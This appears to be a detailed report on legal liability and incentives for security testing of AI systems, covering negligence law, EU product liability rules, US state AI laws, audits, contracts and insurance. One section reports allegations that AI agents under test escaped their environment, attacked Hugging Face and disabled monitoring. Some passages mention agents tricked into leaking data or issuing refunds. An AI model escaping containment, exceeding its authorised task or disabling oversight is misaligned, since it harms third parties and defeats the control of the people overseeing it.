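Duty and damage are often hard to prove in a negligence claim over an AI system that leaks data or loses money. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that American law imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. But most security failures of AI systems cause no physical injury, and many American courts refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence unless an exception applies. A shop that loses money through a supplier's flawed agent therefore usually has to claim under its contract, which may cap the supplier's liability.

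People who entrusted their data to a company have a better argument. After hackers took data about OpenAI's users in November 2025, one user sued OpenAI and the analytics company Mixpanel for breaching a duty to safeguard that data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025).

California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability just by arguing that the system acted autonomously, as *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

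### When a test is a reasonable precaution

The best-known rule for deciding whether a company took enough care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Someone on board could have reported the leak, and nearby tugs could have pumped out the water. Judge Learned Hand held the barge's owner partly responsible and wrote the reasoning as a formula. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss, failing to take the precaution is negligent when:

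*B* < *P* × *L*

For a security test, *P* should be the amount by which the test reduces the probability of a breach. In the earlier example, outsiders stood to lose $3 million and the test lowered the yearly chance of a breach by 1.5 percentage points, so it was worth $45,000 to them, less than its $50,000 price. Using the full 5% chance of a breach would overstate that value as $150,000, three times the price of the test.

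| Losses counted | Size of the loss | Yearly benefit of the test | Is skipping a $50,000 test negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' only | $3 million | $45,000 | no |
| Outsiders' and the company's | $5 million | $75,000 | yes |

Legal scholars disagree about which row is right. In *Does Risk to Oneself Increase the Care Owed to Others?* (2000), Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat observed that American law usually counts only the risk to others, and argued that it should also count the risk to oneself. *Carroll Towing* doesn't settle the question, because the barge's owner was also one of the victims. If courts count only outsiders' losses, a company can decide not to buy a test worth $75,000 in total. The test saves the company $30,000, which is too little to justify the price, and saves outsiders $45,000, which is too little to make skipping it negligent.

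The claimant can choose which missing precaution to complain about. For example, a $10,000 test that removed only a tenth of the risk would be worth $15,000 to outsiders, so skipping it would be negligent under either row of the table. Judges and juries rarely have figures this precise, and most just decide what a reasonable company would have done.

### When nobody else tests

A company that skips security tests may be liable even if its competitors skip them too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, and most tug owners did not supply one. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

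What other companies do is still evidence of what is reasonable. The argument for radios was stronger than the argument for AI testing is today, because reliable radio sets were cheap and their purpose was obvious. AI red teaming still has no settled standard, so a court has less reason to condemn every company that skips it. A standard would weaken that excuse and give careful companies a way to show they acted reasonably. Trout and colleagues list controlling legal risk among the uses of technical standards.

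Simple omissions are harder to defend. California sued the genetic-testing company 23andMe in 2026 for failing to take "basic steps" to protect data, according to Willkie's *California sues 23andMe for cybersecurity deficiencies linked to 2023 data breach* (2026). In the 2023 breach, attackers got into about 14,000 accounts by trying passwords stolen elsewhere, then used a coding error in a feature for finding relatives to take data on millions of people.

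### Would the test have found the flaw?

In *The T.J. Hooper*, the missing radios mattered because storm warnings were broadcast and other tugs that heard them took shelter. Someone suing over an untested AI system needs similar evidence that the test would have changed the outcome. The usual standard of proof is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%.

A claimant could prove that the company breached its duty by skipping a test and still lose on causation. If the claimant knows only that the test would have cut the risk by 30%, there is only a 30% chance that it would have prevented this particular incident. Arguing that the company should have bought the cheaper $10,000 test makes breach of duty easier to prove but causation harder, because that test had only a 10% chance of preventing the incident.

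Evidence about the particular flaw can improve those odds. A tester has a 63% chance of catching the earlier attack, which works 1% of the time, in 100 attempts. If the company then had a 75% chance of fixing the flaw in time, the chance that testing would have led to a timely fix is about 48%, and the claimant narrowly loses. The claimant would have a much stronger case about the missing address check that Meta blamed for the Instagram breach, because a tester who tried the trick once would probably have seen it work.

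Some American courts make causation easier to prove. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain kind of harm, and that harm then happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. On that reasoning, a company that should have tested for prompt injection could not easily avoid liability by arguing that tests sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

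Yao proposes using an agent's interaction log as the main evidence of what went wrong. A detailed log could show which instruction the attacker used and which permission the attack exploited. An expert could then repeat the attack on the released version and estimate how quickly a tester would have found it.

The harm must also be foreseeable, which is harder to judge for a system that chooses its own steps. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A developer could have predicted that an agent able to make commitments would sometimes make one without permission, though nobody could have predicted that particular deal. A tester could have checked whether the agent asked for permission before committing.

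Yao accepts that this broader view of foreseeability helps establish a duty of care, but argues that it does not settle how to divide blame between the user and the developer. A criminal may also share the blame, but this does not necessarily protect the company, because security precautions are meant to keep criminals out.

### Product liability in the European Union

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI systems. An older product can come under the new rules if its maker substantially modifies it after that date, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

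Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that this phrase was already in the European Commission's 2022 proposal, so companies have had four years to prepare for it. If a hacker exploits a defect, the hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply security updates within its control, so one test before release offers limited protection.

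The directive gives claimants two kinds of help with evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test reports. The order must be proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose evidence that it should have disclosed
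- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm
- the harm results from an obvious malfunction in reasonably foreseeable use

If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the harm, a court may presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

Careful testing helps the manufacturer mainly by preventing defects. A company that tested thoroughly but missed a defect is still liable, unless it has a defence such as proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed it. That defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company can't rely on it just because it didn't look for the defect. Member states may restrict the defence.

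The directive does not cover many AI security losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used for business do not count. A customer whose family photographs disappear after an attack might have a claim, but a shop that pays false refunds does not, and neither does a company in PocketOS's position that loses its database. A leak of personal data counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The directive therefore gives makers of AI systems for homes, cars and hospitals a much stronger reason to test than makers of customer-service agents.

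When product liability law covers the harm, it can reach further up the supply chain than a contract can. A victim can sue the manufacturer of the finished product and, in some cases, the model provider as the maker of a defective component. Neither can use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to the victim.

EU governments had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first adoption around the start of that year. By the middle of the year, many countries were still not making progress and the published drafts already differed, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. The directive is meant to prevent most such differences by barring governments from adopting stricter or weaker rules except where it allows them. If a country misses the deadline, a victim there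 generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The court would apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims over AI in Europe, including claims from businesses whose losses the product liability directive does not cover, still depend on each country's rules.

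### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over harm that began during a security test. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking ability, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to KQED, the agents had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

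California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

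California alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or left out protections that its public models have, ran the models in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring promised in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

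California's first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The claim concerns both the unauthorised access to other organisations' systems and OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements about safety. The second claim is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This resembles the weighing in the Hand formula, but California is not suing for negligence and doesn't have to prove a particular victim's loss the way a negligence claimant would.

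The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Counting 80 incidents would give $400,000, while counting each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack would give $88 million. The court-ordered changes could cost a company of OpenAI's size more than either penalty.

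OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It said that it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is widespread. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that evaluators such as the nonprofit METR have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions, to control models under test. Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies under the same law, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive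 Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But under *The T.J. Hooper*, common practice would not be a complete defence for OpenAI, at least in a negligence case.

No court has yet ruled on the allegations, but they show that testing can create liability as well as reduce it. California objects to unsafe testing rather than to testing itself, so a developer of highly capable models has to budget for secure isolation and constant monitoring as part of an evaluation. The state also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments.

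The risk is much smaller for a shop testing a refund agent, but a careless tester could still send real payments, email real customers or expose their records. Testing on a separate copy of the system with invented accounts avoids most of this. The shop also needs permission before testing a supplier's systems, because an unauthorised test may be a crime.

### When test results become evidence

Some companies hesitate to test because the report could later help someone sue them. A pre-launch report of a flaw that the company never fixed can prove that it knew about the danger. In the United States, knowingly ignoring a serious danger can also lead to punitive damages, which punish the company on top of compensating the victim. Such evidence could be damaging in a case like Florida's suit against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. The state alleges that the company suppressed internal safety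 warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

Destroying records is usually unlawful once a lawsuit is likely. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all related material, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Information a company publishes voluntarily can also be used in court. California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring.

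Companies sometimes try to keep reports out of court by having lawyers commission the work. Legal privilege can protect confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related American rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Both are unlikely to cover routine testing before release, since its main purpose is to improve the product. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had helped commission the report, but the court found that the bank would have obtained a similar one for business reasons anyway. Privilege also does not cover the underlying facts, so an opposing lawyer can still ask an engineer under oath whether the company knew about a flaw.

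Secrecy can also make the test less useful. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods drew on more than 60 interviews and found that lawyers managing breach investigations often discouraged written reports or recommendations and limited who could see the findings. If companies handled AI tests the same way, the engineers who had to fix a flaw might never see a full description of it.

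A record of testing and repair can also be a company's best evidence that it took reasonable care. The record is most persuasive if it shows what the testers tried, how the company ranked the flaws, who repaired them and whether a second test confirmed the repair. Some statutes reward such precautions directly. A company that refuses to test can still be negligent, because negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have known as well as what this one knew.

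A company that tests a system without fixing the flaws it finds can still be worse off than one that doesn't test. The table shows the earlier breach, with its $3 million loss to outsiders, under different chances that a claimant could prove negligence. Those chances are invented, but their order is plausible.

| What the company does | Yearly chance of a breach | Chance that a claim succeeds | Expected liability |
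|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the test | 5% | 20% | $30,000 |
| Tests but repairs nothing | 5% | 80% | $120,000 |
| Tests and repairs | 3.5% | 10% | $10,500 |

Testing and repairing reduces the expected liability by $19,500 a year compared with skipping the test. It also saves $30,000 on the company's own losses, for a total of $49,500, just short of the $50,000 price. The example leaves out legal fees, which could easily make the test worth buying.

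No company fixes every flaw, and explaining in writing why one was not worth fixing carries legal risk. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Kip Viscusi asked mock jurors to judge companies whose products had killed people. The jurors tended to punish companies more harshly if they had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the lives it would save, even though the Hand formula calls for that comparison. People may react less strongly to a calculation about false refunds than to one about deaths, but a company that leaves a dangerous flaw in place cannot count on a careful cost-benefit analysis to protect it. It could instead remove the permission that makes the flaw dangerous and record the change.

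## Which laws and contracts require or reward security testing?

Very few laws in force in December 2026 require a company to attack its own AI system before releasing it. The European Union's AI Act imposes the clearest duty, but only on developers of the most capable models. Texas gives companies a defence if they find certain violations through red teaming, but most security flaws don't violate the Texas law. For an ordinary business, the strongest pressure to test probably comes from customers who won't sign a contract unless the system has been tested.

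| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires or offers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | providers of the most capable general-purpose models | adversarial testing | in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | providers of high-risk AI systems | resistance to attack | from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | largest model developers | published safety plan and summaries of assessments | in force |
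| New York RAISE Act | largest model developers | published safety plan and summaries of assessments | from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | largest model developers | yearly independent audit | audits from 2028 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | developers and deployers | defence for violations found by testing | in force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | companies whose AI affects important decisions about people | documents and notices, no test | from 1 January 2027, enforcement uncertain |
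| Ohio Data Protection Act | businesses that hold personal data | defence for a recognised security programme | in force |
| California SB 813 | AI companies that volunteer | audit that a court may consider | from 1 January 2027 |

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A provider with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than the price of any testing contract described earlier.

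The tests must cover large-scale dangers, such as help with building weapons, so a provider could pass them with a model that can still be tricked by a fake refund request. A voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply, also calls for outside evaluators in many cases.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", but leaves the method to the provider. Article 9 requires testing before release against metrics chosen in advance, but does not specify adversarial testing. A provider would still struggle to show that its system resists attack without such testing.

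High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include tools for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. A shop's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 15 of the Act would give the shop no reason to test it.

The EU has also postponed these duties. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products as a safety component, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The delay is meant to give standards bodies time to finish the technical standards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay applies to the Act's high-risk chapter. Article 55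 is in a different chapter.

Older security rules already require some businesses to test their systems. New York's financial regulator requires most of the banks and insurers it licenses to run a penetration test at least once a year. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires most financial companies to test the systems behind their critical or important functions every year. Both rules can easily cover an AI agent with access to customers' accounts, although neither singles out AI.

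### Disclosure and audits in American states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and put most of their duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that builds its agent on another developer's model has no duties under either law. New York lawmakers rewrote their law in 2026 to match California's more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

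The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the RAISE amendments, requires a large developer to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and then follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

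Both laws therefore require disclosure rather than a specific test. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. But a developer that promises in its plan to red-team every model must then do it, because New York can penalise a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague.

New York's penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Britain's price range for a study of model safeguards went up to £900,000, so a developer that skipped a study of that size would save at least as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation. The threat of bad publicity or a lawsuit over a misleading safety plan probably matters more than the fines.

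From 2028, Illinois will require its largest AI developers to have an outside auditor check each year whether they followed their safety plans. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion column, points out that the law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent but creates no licence for them. Accounting firms know how to audit a company against a written plan but lack experience with advanced models. Specialist AI evaluators have that experience, but many have research relationships with the companies they would audit. The law does not require auditors to attack the model, so the audit will lead to more security testing only if the developer's plan includes it.

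### How a company would use the Texas defence

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who does business in Texas, offers a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the official text, provides that a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing".

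The defence covers only violations of that Act, which mostly bans deliberate misconduct. Companies may not, for example, build AI intended to encourage suicide or crime, or use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A flaw that lets a customer claim a $10,000 refund breaks none of these rules, so the defence does not apply to the shop.

Biometric data are an exception. A violation of Texas's older biometric privacy law also counts as a violation of the AI Act, and the older law requires companies to protect fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans with reasonable care. Suppose a shop's telephone assistant recognises customers by their voices, and a red team finds after launch that a caller can make it send out other people's voiceprints. If poor security caused the leak, the shop could try to use the defence as follows:

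1. It keeps a dated record of the test, showing who found the flaw and how, so that it can later prove that testing led to the discovery.
2. It repairs the flaw, tests the repair and changes its policies to prevent a repeat.
3. If someone complains to the attorney general, the state can demand documents about the system's known limitations, safeguards and evaluation results. The shop hands over its test records.
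4. The attorney general must send written notice of a violation and wait 60 days before suing. The shop uses that time to send a written statement that it has cured the violation, with evidence. If it has, the state cannot sue.
5. If the attorney general sues anyway, perhaps because nobody can recall a leaked voiceprint, the shop presents its test records in court as a defence. It can also ask for an expedited hearing.

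The defence is worth most when the company cannot cure the violation. A company can avoid the $10,000 to $12,000 penalty for a curable violation by curing it in time. The penalty for an incurable violation is $80,000 to $200,000, so avoiding one would cover the cost of the $50,000 test in the earlier examples.

The state cannot collect civil penalties for a system that nobody has deployed, so a company that finds and fixes a violation through testing before release does not need a legal defence for it.

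The Act does not expressly require a company to repair what it finds in a test, or to find the violation before the attorney general does, in order to use the defence. A company that found a dangerous flaw and left it in place could argue that it was protected, but a court might well reject that reading.

Under the version of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* that lawmakers passed, a company that finds a violation through red teaming can qualify for a defence against liability without following a recognised risk-management framework. The framework is a condition only for violations found through an internal review. Mondaq's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* could give the impression that it applies to red teaming too.

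A company can also use the defence if it learns of a violation through "feedback" from someone who believes one has occurred. A company that never tests might therefore get the same protection from a customer's complaint, which weakens the incentive to test. The defence applies only to the attorney general's claims under this Act. It does not stop a customer from suing for negligence, and the older biometric law has its own penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

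### Colorado drops its reward for testing

Colorado's original AI law, passed in 2024, would have offered a similar but stricter defence. To use it, a company had to find the violation through feedback, red teaming or internal review, fix it, and follow a recognised risk-management framework. The law also required many companies to assess their systems' risks.

Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, before those duties took effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* compares the two laws, listing impact assessments and risk-management programmes under the old one and "None" under the new one. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*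 (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers AI that influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It requires developers to tell deployers about a system's "known limitations", including known risks. This could discourage testing slightly, since a developer that looks for flaws will have more to disclose than one that doesn't. The requirement could also help careful developers, if deployers learn to distrust short lists of limitations. Complying with the law is no defence to claims under other laws.

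Colorado's replacement for its AI Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). LawFuel reported in mid-2026 that a court had paused enforcement until 14 days after it rules on a request from xAI to block the law. xAI was to make that request once the state finished writing its detailed rules.

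### Ohio's safe harbour for data breaches

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects companies that took specified precautions. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, is the best-known American example in cybersecurity. When hackers steal personal data and the victims sue for negligence, the company has a defence if its written security programme "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as one from the US standards agency NIST or the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit.

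The programme has to suit the company's size, budget and the sensitivity of its data. It has to include testing only to the extent that the chosen framework requires it. The Center for Internet Security's controls, for example, include penetration testing for larger organisations but not in the basic set meant for small ones, so a small Ohio business might qualify without hiring a tester.

The defence does not cover claims for breach of contract or actions by regulators. Other states have copied the idea but offer less protection. Connecticut protects qualifying companies only from punitive damages, and Texas does the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

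An AI law like Ohio's could refer to an outside testing standard, so lawmakers would not have to rewrite it whenever attacks change. But AI red teaming does not yet have an equivalent to the established security frameworks Ohio could choose from. A company could satisfy a general framework without checking whether its AI agent follows instructions hidden in an email.

### Should approval from a licensed verifier protect a company?

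Some campaigners want governments to license private organisations to check AI systems, with legal protection for companies that pass. California's SB 813, the strongest early version, originally offered "civil immunity" for harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The legislation tracker BillTrack50 describes a 2025 version with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which means a court assumes that a certified company was careful unless the claimant proves otherwise.

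California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the fact that a company had an audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model. Audits remain voluntary. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a press release from its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, but the state has until May to publish the requirements for becoming a verifier.

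Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verification model and campaigns for it, argues that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. Under its approach, the government would set the goal, competing verifiers would improve their methods, and verifiers whose work failed in practice would lose their licences. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would create such a system for the most capable models.

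A presumption of reasonable care would also strengthen the financial case for testing. In the earlier example, testing and repairing saved a company $49,500 a year, just under the $50,000 price. The table adds a certificate that cuts the chance of a successful claim to 2%, which is an invented figure.

| What the company does | Yearly chance of a breach | Chance that a claim succeeds | Company's expected liability | Outsiders' expected loss before compensation |
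|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the test | 5% | 20% | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Tests and repairs | 3.5% | 10% | $10,500 | $105,000 |
| Tests, repairs and gets a certificate | 3.5% | 2% | $2,100 | $105,000 |
| Gets a certificate without testing | 5% | 2% | $3,000 | $150,000 |

With the certificate, testing and repairing saves the company $57,900 a year, including $30,000 of its own losses. The certificate is worth buying on these terms if it costs less than $7,900. But if a lenient verifier would certify the company without a real test, the company would save $27,000 in liability and spend nothing on testing. It would choose that verifier, and outsiders would be no safer than before and much less likely to win compensation.

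In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl compares AI verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their packages of loans, and if one agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government approval, but any penalty for an inaccurate rating would come years later, while losing a client cost them money immediately. Scholl expects AI verifiers to face the same temptation to give favorable ratings if the companies they check can choose and pay them.

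California's companion law, AB 1405, bars auditors from checking their own earlier work or taking on clients in which they have a financial interest that could affect their judgement. It also requires them to keep their records for at least ten years. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who backed both laws, has warned that a conflict of interest can arise because evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

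The wording of SB 813 reduces the danger because a judge can give a weak audit little weight. But it also means a company can't know in advance how much protection an audit will provide. A legislature that wanted a firm presumption could limit it to the attacks the verifier tested and withdraw it if the company left serious flaws unrepaired.

Congress could still override some of these state laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, third-party audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. In November, one of its sponsors proposed that stricter state laws remain in force. Congress had not passed any comprehensive AI law as of early December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

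### What contracts require

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal losses. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment is an unusual example because it makes some customers test their products. Microsoft promises to defend business customers against claims that its AI's output infringes someone's copyright. For customers who build products on the OpenAI models it hosts, the required precautions, as Microsoft published them in 2025, include:

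- instructions to the model not to infringe copyright
- filters for protected material and for attempts to get round the model's restrictions
- an evaluation of the product, by red teaming or systematic measurement, for copied material
- a report of the results and repairs, which the customer must keep and give to Microsoft if someone makes a claim

The customer's financial reward for testing covers only copyright problems. If an attacker tricks the same product into leaking customer records, the commitment does not cover the loss. OpenAI's indemnity for business customers also concerns intellectual property. It excludes cases where the customer ignored or switched off safety features, but does not require testing.

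Liability caps affect security testing more directly. If the refund agent's developer had faced a cap of $100,000 instead of $60,000, the $70,000 test would have been worth buying. A shop with enough bargaining power could ask for that higher cap or require the test in the contract.

Colorado's new law voids contract terms that would make a developer cover a deployer's share of liability for an unlawfully discriminatory decision, or the reverse, with an exception for developers whose product the deployer misused. Companies may still insure against such claims. Because the rule concerns discrimination, developers and deployers can still decide by contract who pays for a security breach.

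Large customers often send suppliers a security questionnaire before they buy. A widely used one from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, includes a question about whether independent testers regularly carry out penetration tests. A supplier that answers no may lose the sale, and one that falsely answers yes could face a claim for misrepresentation. Suppose a developer expects to sell its agent to ten companies, at a profit of $20,000 each, and three of them insist on seeing a test report. Without the report the developer loses $60,000, so a $50,000 test pays for itself even if nobody ever attacks the product. The developer can check this calculation with its sales staff, without estimating the chance of a breach. But if customers ask only whether a test took place, the supplier has a reason to buy the cheapest one.

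The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial companies to run advanced penetration tests. If a supplier's technology supports a critical or important function at one of these companies, the contract must require the supplier to cooperate in the tests. A start-up selling an AI assistant to a large bank may therefore have to accept realistic attacks on its product, even though the AI Act does not require them.

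Governments can also set conditions as buyers. An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, with tests that reflect the results they expect in practice. This is closer to performance evaluation than to red teaming. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has traditionally required an independent penetration test for services that handle more sensitive data, but ordinary penetration tests may not include prompt injection.

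Public buyers in Europe can use voluntary model contract clauses, published with the European Commission's support, that include the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A city buying a system to screen job applicants could use them to make resistance to attack a contractual duty now, before Article 15 of the Act applies in December 2027.

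## Do insurance policies cover losses caused by AI?

Most business insurance neither names AI losses nor excludes them, so a company may not know whether its insurer will pay until it makes a claim. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A few specialist insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI losses.

### Which policy covers which loss

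Businesses usually buy several policies, each for a different kind of loss. The list of disputes in this table is based on two guides in National Law Review, one on types of policy and one on how insurers contest AI claims.

| Policy | What it mainly covers | An AI loss it might cover | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | injuries, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation | a chatbot's dangerous advice injures a customer | whether the harm was an accident |
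| Cyber | data breaches, ransomware, recovery and lost income | an attacker tricks an agent into sending out customers' records | whether a security failure caused the loss |
| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | clients' claims over negligent work, including faulty software | a developer's agent damages a client's business | whether relying on AI output counts as a professional service |
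| Directors' and officers' | claims over how managers ran the company | investors sue over false statements about AI security | whether the claim is really about a product or service |

Which policy applies can depend more on how the claimant frames the case than on the technology. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a guide for policyholders from the law firm Fenwick, calls this "classification risk". If a shop's AI agent leaks a customer's address, the claim probably belongs under the cyber policy, but a claim that the same agent falsely called a competitor a fraud belongs under general liability.

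The $10,000 false refund from the first example fits none of these policies well, because the shop has lost its own money and nobody is suing it. CSIS notes that losses of financial assets need a separate crime policy, which most companies do not have. Some cyber policies cover payment fraud, but the shop would have to check whether that cover applies when the fraud deceives a machine rather than an employee.

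CSIS also reproduces a table in which the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight types of policy. Of the 112 combinations, 13 offered cover and nine offered limited cover. CSIS overstates insurers' retreat from AI by treating the other 90 as evidence of it. A company needs only one policy that covers each risk, and some policies were never meant to cover some of these risks. An employment policy, for example, would not have paid for patent infringement, with or without AI.

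### Why insurers are ending silent cover

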